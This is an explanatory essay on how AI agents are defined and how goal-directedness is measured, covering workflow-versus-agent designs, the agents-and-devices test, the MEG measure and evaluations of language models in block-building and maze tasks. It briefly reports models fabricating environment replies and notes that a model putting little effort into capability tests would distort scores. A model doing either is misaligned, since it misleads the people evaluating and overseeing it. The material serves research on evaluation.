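The third design is the hardest to reconcile with Anthropic's definition. In its guide, Anthropic says that the central model, not the developer, determines the subtasks, and gives the example of coding products that change many files at once. Such a model seems to direct its own process. Ou lists the same pattern among the loops found inside agents.

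Adding a loop does not settle whether a system is an agent either. In a method called Reflexion, a system uses feedback from a failed attempt in its next one. *CB-Orchestrator* (2026) classifies Reflexion as a workflow, but Ou includes it among agent loops. *Workflow vs. Agent*, an online explainer, distinguishes the two by whether a script or a policy determines the order of steps at run time, not by whether there is a loop. This test is sensible, but a script is also a policy in the general sense of a rule for choosing actions, so the test needs an account of which policies count as scripts.

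The number of functions a model can call is a poor guide too. A model in a loop with only a weather lookup function can decide little except which town to ask about and when to stop. If its only function is a command line, it can edit files, send email or wipe a disk. The model chooses the next step in both cases, so the definitions classify the two systems the same way, even though they differ greatly in what they can do.

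Some designs combine fixed and free parts so thoroughly that neither label fits. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) proposes one in which ordinary code controls execution and calls the model only where a task needs judgment. But when the model judges that more work is needed, it can invoke another function, which makes its own calls to the model. Programmers wrote every function, but nobody fixed in advance which ones would run or how often. The paper places this design between a hard-coded program and an agent that can do anything "but guarantees nothing".

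### Agents that other agents use as tools

A coding agent can ask a second agent to review its changes. It sends a request and gets back a report, as it would with a spell checker, and Ou lists "other agents" among the tools an agent may have. The reviewer still reads files and chooses its own next step, so it is an agent even though the coding agent uses it as a tool.

Fixed processes can contain agents in the same way. According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), many office automation platforms that predate language-model agents now offer blocks that invoke such agents. A company could build a payroll process that always runs the same five steps, one of which passes illegible timesheets to an agent that decides whom to email about them. The process as a whole would still be a workflow, even though one step uses an agent. The reverse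 also occurs in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026), which describes a main agent that starts a fixed workflow, some of whose steps are themselves agents.

Such nesting matters for oversight. If a company requires human sign-off for every agent but lists the reviewer as one of the coding agent's tools, it may not notice that the rule should also apply to the reviewer.

### The person who obeys without reading

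Suppose the developer with the chat window stops reading the model's replies. He pastes each command into his computer, pastes the result back into the chat, and repeats this until a reply indicates that the task is finished. The computer may run the same commands as it would with a scaffold, but more slowly, because the developer is doing by hand what the scaffold would do automatically.

The chat program is still a tool by Karnofsky's test, because it only displays its output. Under the definitions based on control flow, the program and the developer together make up an agent, because the model now chooses each next step. This second result is right if agent status belongs to the whole arrangement, because the developer is part of it. But it means two people can use identical software and only one of them will have formed an agent with it.

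Karnofsky could reply that the developer may start reading again at any time, and that the program was never trying to get him to obey. Both points have some merit. A person who glances at one command in ten will catch some disasters that a scaffold without approvals would let through. But displaying an answer only gives a person the opportunity to refuse it, and how much safety that provides depends on how often the person checks. Gwern argues that people check a tool less the more they trust it, and calls drivers who follow their navigation software "appendages" of the tool.

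### Why engineers use these definitions anyway

These objections are less damaging because the definitions aren't meant to cover every possible machine. Engineers mostly use them to decide how to build something with a language model, and the distinction is useful for that purpose. *Agentic AI for Particle-Based Simulation* (2026), which aims to automate computer models of debris flows, considers letting a language model run the whole process but rejects this because the model would have to work out the correct order of steps on every run and could mishandle steps that should always happen. Instead, the paper fixes the order in code and uses agents only where the process needs adaptive reasoning.

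Engineers can also check much of the distinction by reading the source code. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* explains that frameworks with quite different interfaces all build the same kind of graph, with steps as nodes and connections that carry data and control between them. The developer fixes this graph when writing the program, so an inspector could read the code and confirm, for example, that every route to a payment passes through a human checkpoint. An agent's code shows which functions it can call and when it has to ask for approval, but not the order in which it will call them.

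It is harder to establish whether an observation changed later work. The date-checking model might receive an error message, ignore it and make the same edit it would have made anyway. To find out, an engineer would have to change the message and rerun the program several times, because a model's output can vary even when its input does not. Wang and colleagues classified their systems without such an experiment. They resolved ambiguous cases among themselves but did not keep the original labels, so nobody can calculate how often they first disagreed.

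The best argument for the definitions is that they identify where a developer stops determining what a program does. A developer can test both branches of a two-way router. A coding agent that calls one of five functions in each of twenty rounds could make 5²⁰ (about 95 trillion) different sequences of calls, even before counting the different inputs it could give each function. Its developer therefore has to inspect a sample of runs. For this reason, LangChain advises developers of more agentic systems to repeat their tests, examine the intermediate steps and build in a way to correct the system while it runs.

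The coding agent differs from a thermostat because nobody wrote the rule it follows, not because it has more possible sequences. A thermostat that can switch the boiler on or off once a minute has 2⁶⁰ possible sequences in an hour, far more than the coding agent, but its designer can still predict it because they wrote its rule. In practice, "language model" in these definitions stands for a rule that nobody wrote, so the definitions work well for today's software but would need rewording for an agent built from anything else. The definitions also leave out goals almost entirely. A model that picked its commands at random would decide the control flow just as much as one that was trying to fix the test.

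## How can goal-directedness be measured from behaviour?

Several measures of goal-directedness assess how much assuming a goal helps predict a system's behaviour. For example, knowing that a coding agent is trying to fix a failing test helps an observer predict its next command, but no goal helps predict the commands of a model that picks them at random. An assessor can apply these measures without looking inside the system.

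Two of the measures quantify Dennett's intentional stance. They calculate how well an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that it is optimising some utility function. One compares those predictions with those of a mechanical rule, and the other with random guesses. A more recent measure, designed for language models, compares a model's actual performance with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities.

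### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) distinguishes two ways of describing a system that receives inputs and produces outputs. A device description gives a rule that maps inputs to outputs, while an agent description gives a utility function and derives the outputs by working out which actions would serve it best. A falling stone is better described as a device, because Newton's laws explain its parabolic path and a wish to reach the ground does not. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is better described as an agent, even though it can play well without looking ahead and so reacts to the board as a device would. A rule for its moves would be an enormous list of numbers, whereas the goal of winning at Go takes only a few words to state.

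To choose between the descriptions, Orseau and colleagues use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of evidence. Before seeing any behaviour, they give each hypothesis a probability of one half. After seeing a sequence of actions, they calculate

P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) / [P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device)].

Each term on the right is an average over many specific models, weighted by how plausible each model was beforehand (its prior weight). The agent term averages over possible utility functions, and the device term averages over possible rules.

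In the general theory, a device whose description as a computer program is ℓ bits long has a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves its weight. But one can rewrite any agent as a device by adding a program that works out the best actions, and the length of that program limits how far the device hypothesis can fall behind the agent hypothesis. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for the computing time they need. This favours the agent hypothesis, which isn't penalised for the time its planning takes, so they also suggest a heavier penalty on utility functions, such as 2^−2ℓ. Orseau and colleagues accept that the idea of an agent doesn't determine how large these penalties should be, and describe the result as a subjective probability that depends on the observer's biases and background knowledge.

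The experiments use simpler priors. A yellow triangle moves up, down, left or right through a gridworld, a simulated maze of square cells containing walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenter chose the triangle's path, and the calculation used only that path and the map.

A device in this world reacts only to its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it. There are 4 possible last moves and 6 possible contents (a wall, nothing or one of the balloons), which makes 24 situations and about 280 trillion possible fixed rules. Under the device hypothesis, all four directions are equally likely at first, and a direction becomes more likely in a situation each time the triangle takes it there. If the triangle has been in a situation *n* times and moved in a certain direction on *k* of them, the probability that it moves in that direction the next time is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 4).

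Under the agent hypothesis, the agent has one of four possible goals, one per balloon, each with a prior weight of one quarter. To allow for mistakes, the agent is assumed to take a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, where every value of ε from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. If *k* of the first *n* moves were best moves toward a balloon, the probability that the next one will be too is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

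Suppose the triangle moves up ten times through empty cells, and each move is the only best one for reaching the red balloon. The agent hypothesis gives this sequence a probability of at least 1/4 × 1/11, or 1/44. The device hypothesis gives it 1/4 × 2/5 × … × 10/13, or 1/286, because it also assigns a higher probability to moving up after each upward move. The probability that the triangle is an agent is then at least about 87%. If the path had turned several corners into unfamiliar situations, the device hypothesis would have given the moves a much lower probability.

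The table shows the published results for six paths. Each score is the negative natural logarithm of a path's probability under one hypothesis, so a lower score means a better prediction.

| Path | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
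| follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent |
| moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device |

The difference of 6.85 means that the straight path to the magenta balloon is about 940 times as probable under the agent hypothesis as under the device hypothesis. The slow route to the blue balloon also counts as an agent's despite its thirty wasted steps, because that balloon is hard to reach by reacting only to what is directly ahead.

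Other results depend heavily on which models the researchers included. For the path that changes balloons, their agent hypothesis allowed the goal to change at step *t* with probability 1/(*t* + 1). Without that allowance, the agent score is 92.14 and the same path looks like the work of a device. On the wall-following path, the triangle may seem to want to avoid walls. Orseau and colleagues reply that this impression fades once one sees the simple rule behind the path, but their list of goals contained only balloons, so the agent hypothesis could not account for the path that way.

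The method also assumes that every system is either an agent or a device, so a high probability for one means only that the other predicted the system's behaviour less well. For the random path, the calculation gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, yet both hypotheses predicted its moves worse than giving each direction a one-in-four chance at every step, which would score 138.6. A probability of one half is the obvious threshold between agents and devices, though Orseau and colleagues do not propose it. Before calculating a probability, an assessor must decide where the system ends, what its inputs and outputs are, how its environment works, and which goals and rules to consider.

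Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, object that this method had been run only in small gridworlds, and propose a ratio that they consider easier to compute. One version takes the probability of getting a policy by drawing a reward function at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it, and divides that by the probability of getting the same policy by drawing one at random. Xu and Rivera estimated such ratios by training a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, on policies for 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions each. The most useful clue was whether a policy chose actions that left the system in the same state, which optimised policies did less often. The score can be computed without naming the system's goal, but it too has no cut-off.

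### Predicting better than chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that does not require listing every possible device. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that it optimises a given utility function than by guessing at random.

The calculation starts with a causal model, which consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and the probability of each effect given its causes. In the main example, a mouse is in the middle of a small grid, and a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right. The model has three variables: the cheese's position *S*, the mouse's move *D* and the outcome *T*, which is whether the mouse gets the cheese. An assessor who suspects that the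 mouse wants cheese labels *D* as a decision and adds a utility function that gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

The next step is to work out what behaviour this utility function predicts. Predicting perfect behaviour would be too strict, because a clumsy mouse may want cheese as well. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of average utility that some policy could reach. At each level, they select the policy with the highest entropy, a measure of randomness that is zero when an action is certain and greatest when all actions are equally likely. The selected policy does exactly that well and is otherwise as random as possible, so it includes no further assumptions about the mouse. These policies together make up the maximum entropy policy set. When there is only one decision to make, they all have the form

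*p*(*d* | *s*) = exp(β E[*U* | *d*, *s*]) / Σ exp(β E[*U* | *d*′, *s*]),

where *d* is an action, *s* is what the system observes, E[*U* | *d*, *s*] is the average utility of taking that action in that situation, and the sum runs over all available actions *d*′. The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the policy concentrates on the best action. If β is negative, the policy favours the worst.

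MEG is the score of whichever policy in this set best predicts what the system really does:

MEG = max E[Σ (log *p*(*D* | *S*) − log(1/*n*))].

E is the average over the system's own behaviour, the sum is over its decisions, and *n* is the number of actions available at each decision. The first logarithm measures how well the policy *p* predicted the action, and the second measures how well a random guess would have done.

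### The mouse that usually finds the cheese

Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8. Its average utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Moving toward the cheese has utility 1 and moving away has utility −1, so the best-matching policy must satisfy

exp(β) / [exp(β) + exp(−β)] = 0.8.

This gives exp(2β) = 4, so β = log 2, or about 0.69 (all logarithms are natural). The average log probability this policy gives to the mouse's moves is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess between two directions gets log(1/2) = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

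A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69. The best-matching policy is the limit as β goes to infinity, which predicts every move with certainty and so scores log 1 = 0. A mouse that always turns right has a MEG of zero for this utility function because, although its moves are perfectly predictable, assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help predict them.

We can read these scores as amounts of evidence. If a mouse goes toward the cheese on 16 of 20 runs, the cheese-seeking policy with β = log 2 makes that record about 47 times as probable as random movement does. The logarithm of 47 is 3.85, which is 20 times the mouse's unrounded MEG. A longer record therefore gives more evidence about a weakly goal-directed mouse without making it more goal-directed.

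The measure also gives a score of 0.69 to a mouse that always runs away from the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result by arguing that consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success. They add that anyone who dislikes it can make the score negative for systems that do worse than random.

### What MacDermott and colleagues proved

Multiplying a utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant to it, does not change MEG. This matters because utility functions have no natural units. An older technique, which infers a system's goals from its behaviour, lacks this property if one inserts a chosen utility function into it. For the mouse that always finds the cheese, the average log probability would be −0.13 with the original utilities but −0.018 with doubled ones, even though the mouse's behaviour is the same. MEG avoids this because β adjusts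 to compensate, halving when the utilities double.

MEG ranges from zero, the score of a system that acts at random, to the sum of log *n* over all the system's decisions, where *n* is the number of options at each decision. A system reaches the maximum if it follows the only optimal policy or the only worst one. The maximum is 0.69 for one choice between two directions and 6.93 for ten such choices, so a score of 0.69 can mean perfect pursuit of a goal in one task and weak pursuit in another.

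The score is zero if the system's decisions have no causal influence on the utility, so by this measure a mouse can't be goal-directed toward tomorrow's weather, however regularly it moves. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) criticise this property in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that in a maze without cheese, all behaviours are equally goal-directed toward the cheese, because they all score zero. They also imagine a mouse beside a black hole that swallows it whichever way it goes, and question whether its moves affect the outcome. The formula gives this mouse a score of zero, because if every policy leads to the same utility, the maximum entropy policy set contains only random movement. That seems right for a measure of evidence, since a mouse that ends up in the black hole regardless has given no sign of wanting to be there.

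An assessor often suspects that a system has a goal without knowing what it is. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown way. In such cases, the assessor chooses a set of target variables and takes the highest MEG of any utility function that depends on them. The targets sometimes have to include things that the system does not affect. For example, a coding agent changes files in different ways for different users, so its behaviour may look aimless unless the target variables include the user's request as well as the files.

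The remaining theorem concerns what MacDermott and colleagues call pseudo-terminal goals, which are intermediate steps that look like final goals. Suppose a system can affect a distant outcome only through a set of intermediate variables, so that its decisions give no further information about the outcome once we know those variables. Then its MEG toward the intermediate variables is at least as high as its MEG toward the distant outcome. The proof gives each intermediate state a utility equal to the average utility of the outcomes it leads to. Every policy then has the same average utility as before, so any prediction based on the distant goal can also be made from the nearer one. For instance, if a coding agent can affect a customer's satisfaction only through the final state of the files, it is at least as goal-directed toward the state of the files as toward the customer's satisfaction.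 An assessor can therefore look for evidence of long-range goals in near-term behaviour.

### Calculating MEG in CliffWorld

Most systems make many decisions in sequence. MacDermott and colleagues give an algorithm for Markov decision processes, which are models in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. It begins with a guess at β and works backward from the last step to find the value of each action:

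*Q*(*s*, *d*) = E[*U* + (1/β) log Σ exp(β *Q*(*s*′, *d*′))].

Here *s*′ is the next state and the sum runs over the actions available there. The logarithm depends on the values of all these actions, each to the extent that a system with this β would choose it, whereas ordinary planning would use only the value of the best one. The algorithm turns these values into a policy, compares that policy's average utility with the real system's, and changes β in proportion to the difference. For the mouse with 80% success, starting from β = 0, the algorithm predicts an average utility of 0. The mouse's actual average is 0.6, so the algorithm raises β until the prediction matches, at β = log 2. The prediction score has a single peak as β varies, so the search cannot settle on the wrong value.

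When the utility function is unknown, the algorithm represents it with a small neural network and adjusts the network along with β. This search can stop at a local maximum, so its result is only a lower bound on the true score.

Both experiments used CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right, but the top-row squares between them are a cliff. It gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for entering a cliff square, and loses 1 for entering any other square. With a probability of 0.3, wind pushes the system one square further up than its move would take it, toward the cliff.

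In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues measured MEG for policies that usually took the best action but sometimes acted at random. With 10% random actions, MEG was 2.4 for the known reward and 26.1 when the algorithm searched for a utility function. At 50% the figures were 0.20 and 2.9, and at 90% both were below 0.1. This decline is expected, since a mostly random system does not appear to pursue anything.

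In the other experiment, the policies were optimal, and MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four.

| Goal squares | MEG, known reward | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the known reward falls because more policies do well when the goal is larger, and reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the system was aiming at it. But the optimal policy still heads for the nearest goal squares, so the search can find a utility function that rewards only those squares. This function predicts the policy's path much better than the known reward does, so the score for an unknown utility function stays high.

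The table also has two irregularities. The known-reward score rises slightly from three goal squares to four, although the task gets easier. With one goal square, the search found a lower score than the known reward gives. That reward is itself a utility function over squares, so the search must have missed the best answer, which MacDermott and colleagues warn can happen.

Comparing the experiments suggests a more troubling problem, which is that a competent system with an occasional fault may look almost aimless even when judged by the correct goal. The optimal policy for a single goal square scores 37.8 for the known reward, but the policy with 10% random actions scores only 2.4. This is probably because a few random steps beside the cliff greatly reduce utility, and MEG matches the policy with others that have an equally poor average utility, most of which behave far more randomly.

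MacDermott and colleagues deliberately gave MEG no threshold. They treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree and regard a continuous score as an advantage over tests that sort systems into agents and non-agents. An assessor using MEG has to supply the decisions, the goal or target variables, and either a causal model or an environment in which to run different policies. The score depends greatly on these choices, and some targets give every deterministic system the maximum. The score also depends on the situations a system encounters. Two nearly identical policies can have very different scores if one turns left at the start and the other turns right, because they then spend their time in different places.

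Goal-directedness is harder to calculate when agents interact. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice that compete for one piece of cheese and respond to each other's moves. The arrows in the causal model then form a loop, which the mathematics does not allow. Techniques from game theory can remove some loops, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Partly for this reason, Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

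### Does a language model use the abilities it has?

MEG gives a low score to a system that tries hard and fails. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, that is reasonable, because failure makes the goal less useful for prediction. But it means that a low score could reflect either weak pursuit of the goal or lack of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to separate the two. Tom Everitt worked on both papers, but the later one defines goal-directedness differently, as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". The formula is

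GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance possible with the model's capabilities − random performance).

A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, and one that does no better than random scores 0. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give towers that average 15 cm. The model could average 16.8 cm if it measured the blocks as carefully as it can, but it averages 16.2 cm. It gains 1.2 cm over random out of a possible 1.8 cm, so its score is 0.67. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has, even if its towers are short.

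The tests take place in a text-based world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. There are four main tasks:

- Information Gathering: build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, without knowing their heights in advance.
- Cognitive Effort: given the heights, state how to divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible.
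- Plan and Execute: build those two towers as well, when each action has a 20% chance of turning into a random one and each reply a 20% chance of including an irrelevant extract from Wikipedia.
- Combined: do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

To estimate what a model is capable of, Everitt and colleagues tested it separately on the parts of each task. For Information Gathering, they asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations. In each, they took the true heights from a real attempt, added random draws from those errors, selected the two blocks that then appeared tallest, and noted their true heights. The average of these heights shows how well the model would do in the full task if it measured as carefully as it did when measuring was its only job.

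For the two-tower tasks, they also recorded how many arrangements a model could think of, how accurately it worked out the towers' heights, whether it picked the best arrangement from a list, and how faithfully it built a requested one. The simulations combined these results in a similar way.

Everitt and colleagues queried eight models in March and April 2025: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also tried "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, but excluded them because these models often made up the environment's replies.

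Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness on some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their small shortfalls on Information Gathering and the Combined task may have been due to chance. The most common failure was taking too few measurements. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor tower without taking them.

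The score depends on how fully a model uses its skill, not just on how skilled it is. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built a requested arrangement almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but they did no better than other models on Plan and Execute, so their scores were lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not complete Plan and Execute perfectly either, but they scored very high because they built about as well in it as when building was the whole task.

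The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across the four tasks, which supports the idea that the score reflects something general about a model. The ranking also roughly matched the results of two other tests. One tested whether a model would rebuild a tower of 15 blocks or give up after it collapsed partway through, though the Gemini models did not fit the pattern there. The other counted how many readings a model took when estimating a single height. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance on Information Gathering, but not to the level that its measuring ability would allow. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its performance worse.

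A simpler explanation, that models get worse as a conversation gets longer, does not fully account for these results, though it may account for some of Gemini 1.5 Flash's. To test it, Everitt and colleagues led the three Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the whole task themselves.

A more serious problem is that the method measures capability by performance. If a model also put little effort into the separate tests, its capability would look lower than it is and its score would be too high. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks require less goal-directedness than long ones. This is plausible, and the drop in measuring on longer tasks supports it, but a model that put equally little effort into every task would still score 1. A model may also score low because it has other aims,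 not because it lacks goals. For example, developers often train models to keep their answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times.

The formula requires a stated goal, a numerical measure of success and a task that divides cleanly into parts. It places a model on a scale from random behaviour to full use of its ability, with no point at which the model becomes an agent. A backup script would score 1 if it copied files as reliably within a larger job as on its own. The score is also of little use for systems that cannot affect the result. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that allowing for capability might deal with a "cheese-craving stone", which cannot move. But the stone's actual and best possible performance both equal its random performance, so the fraction is zero divided by zero.

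### Tests of newer models

The block-building tests are also too easy to distinguish the best models. *GDM paper*, a comment on GreaterWrong, a mirror of a rationalist forum, puts Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, and argues that the tests therefore can't show whether later models are more goal-directed. The criticism is fair if the aim is to track progress. No one seems to have published a rerun of the formula on newer models, so its results describe systems that are now more than a year and a half old.

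Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a later model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, with a different score. The model received a text map of a maze and moved one step at a time toward a goal square. The main behavioural score, the share of its moves that were optimal, fell as the mazes grew larger and gained more walls, but did not change significantly when the researchers rotated or reflected a maze, or swapped the start and the goal. The model's behaviour seems to depend more on the task than on the particular layout.

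When the researchers added a key and a locked door that blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. After they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. In another maze, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key 67% of the time. An object that only looks relevant to the task can therefore draw the model away from the goal it was given, or toward one way of reaching it.

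This score does not correct for capability. Arghal and colleagues note that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of goal-directedness, so the lower scores in large mazes do not show that the model was less goal-directed there. Even leading models had wandered back and forth when only part of a maze was visible, and partly for this reason they gave the model a full map. Like the other measures, theirs has no cut-off between agents and non-agents.

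## Why can a thermostat count as goal-directed?

A measure such as MEG tests a system's behaviour against a utility function, but whatever the system does, an assessor can afterwards write down a function that its behaviour maximises. If maximising some utility function were enough for having a goal, everything would have a goal. The thermostat is a popular example of this problem, but a harder case than most because its utility function is simple and natural.

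### Utility functions that fit anything

Ng and Russell (2000) ran into this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, when they tried to infer from a system's behaviour what reward it was maximising, so that a machine could learn a skill by watching an expert. A reward here is a utility that the system receives step by step. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, every policy is optimal for that reward. No action changes it, so a working thermostat, a broken one and a stone all maximise it.

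Ng and Russell responded by looking for a reward function under which the observed policy beats other policies by as wide a margin as possible. This rules out a reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy ties under it.

Rohin Shah's post *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) gives a utility function that fits any chosen policy and leaves no ties:

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the system would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

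The function scores each step of a system's behaviour given its history, which is everything the system has observed and done so far. The system scores 1 at every step by behaving as it does, and any other behaviour would score less. Over 100 readings, a thermostat scores 100 on its own version of this function. A thermostat whose switch has jammed also scores 100, on a version that gives 1 for leaving the boiler on.

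The zero reward fits all behaviour, so it can't be used to predict any. Shah's function predicts one system's behaviour perfectly, but only because it is copied from that behaviour. MEG is zero for the zero reward, but not for Shah's function. MacDermott and colleagues accept that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions if the assessor allows a wide enough range of utility functions. They therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it outputs would reveal little.

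### Does coherent behaviour imply a goal?

Shah was answering a claim about very capable AI that rests on "coherence arguments", which are meant to show that a rational agent has consistent preferences. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each exchange. After three exchanges, a trader can return this person to the original drink, three pence poorer. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the average value of some utility function. A superintelligent AI would presumably leave no inconsistencies for people to notice, so it would look to us like a utility maximiser. Some people inferred from this that it would pursue goals, with terrible results if the goals were slightly wrong.

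Shah agrees that such an AI would look like a utility maximiser, but replies that this rules out no behaviour. A robot that constantly twitches maximises a utility function, as does an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", or one that follows a randomly generated list of actions. None of them has a goal in the ordinary sense, and nobody could exploit them as the trader exploits the drinker.

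The theorem has very little content if utility can depend on whole histories, because the drinker may enjoy going round the circle and think it worth three pence. It has more if utility depends only on snapshots, meaning the state of the world at one moment, but Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI's preferences concern snapshots.

To the objection that a twitching robot is not intelligent, Shah replies that it could contain an excellent predictor of the future that has no effect on its movements. Shah admits that nobody would build such a robot, but that is a fact about people and does not follow from the theorem. Another proposal defines a system's preferences by what it would choose between two histories given plenty of time to think. That definition seems to apply to a thermostat or a rock too. Anyone who says that a rock can't choose then has to explain what choosing means for an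 AI in a way that excludes the rock.

The replies mostly dispute the construction's importance, not the construction itself. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts the argument as technically sound but argues that it misses a connection between coherence and goals, and looks for that connection in program length. Adding a utility function for twitching and a procedure for maximising it does not shorten a program that makes a robot twitch. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence still pushes systems toward consistently making favoured outcomes more likely. A system with conflicting preferences loses by its own standards, so it can gain by removing the conflict. This seems right about the drinker, but the twitching robot has no conflict to remove.

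A better reason to expect AI systems to have goals is that developers train them on outcomes. If a coding agent is rewarded in training when the tests pass, training will soon remove any preference for particular sequences of commands unless those commands help. This argument is empirical and does not depend on the theorem.

### A thermostat against a coding agent

A thermostat's utility function isn't contrived, because it depends on the room's temperature rather than the thermostat's own movements, and anyone can read the target temperature off the dial. There is therefore no obvious reason for a thermostat to score lower on MEG.

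The following example is invented. Suppose a thermostat takes 100 readings in a room that is always clearly too warm or too cold. Each time, exactly one of its two options, boiler on or boiler off, is right, and the thermostat always chooses it. Suppose also that a coding agent makes 20 decisions with four options each. It picks the best option with probability 0.7 and each of the other three, which are equally bad, with probability 0.1. All the decisions are independent.

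The thermostat's MEG is log 2, or 0.69, per decision, the same as for a mouse that always finds the cheese. The policy that best matches the coding agent has the same probabilities as the agent itself. Its average log probability is

0.7 log 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 log 0.1 = −0.94.

A random guess among four options scores log(1/4) = −1.39, and the difference is 0.45.

| | Thermostat | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
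| Options at each decision | 2 | 4 |
| Probability of the best option | 1 | 0.7 |
| MEG per decision | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Number of decisions | 100 | 20 |
| Total MEG | 69 | 8.9 |
| Highest possible total | 69 | 27.7 |
| Share of the highest possible | 1.0 | 0.32 |

The figures measure evidence against random behaviour, so they do not show that the thermostat is nearly eight times as much of an agent. The thermostat's record is 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable if it is aiming at 20 °C as if it were choosing by coin toss. If the coding agent takes the best option 14 times out of 20, its record is about 7,500 times as probable under the corresponding goal as under random choice. Both records are strong evidence against chance, and the thermostat's is stronger partly because the assessor watched it for longer. At the same success rate, the coding agent would also reach 69 after about 156 decisions.

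Dividing by the highest possible total removes the effect of length, but it gives the thermostat the top score, which even a flawless coding agent could only match. The ratio doesn't account for how hard it is to find the best option. A thermostat compares a temperature with a setting, while a coding agent may have to read thousands of lines of code, and this difference affects MEG only through the number of options.

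That number is partly the assessor's choice. If the coding agent chooses among 1,000 possible commands instead of four, still picks the best with probability 0.7, and spreads the rest evenly over 999 equally bad ones, its total over 20 decisions rises to about 84, above the thermostat's. MacDermott and colleagues warn that dividing a decision into finer options can affect the score. The comparison therefore doesn't show that thermostats generally score higher than coding agents on MEG, but it does show that a high score isn't enough to make something an agent, unless one is willing to count thermostats as agents.

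A more basic problem is that MEG compares goal-directed behaviour with random behaviour, whereas the serious alternative for a thermostat is that it follows a rule. Orseau and colleagues do consider rules, and they put the thermostat on a "knife edge". It can be described as a device that starts heating below a set temperature or as an agent that keeps the temperature close to the setting. The two descriptions are about equally simple and predict its behaviour equally well. Watching the thermostat for longer therefore can't decide between them, and the probability that it is an agent stays at the value set by the assessor's prior weights.

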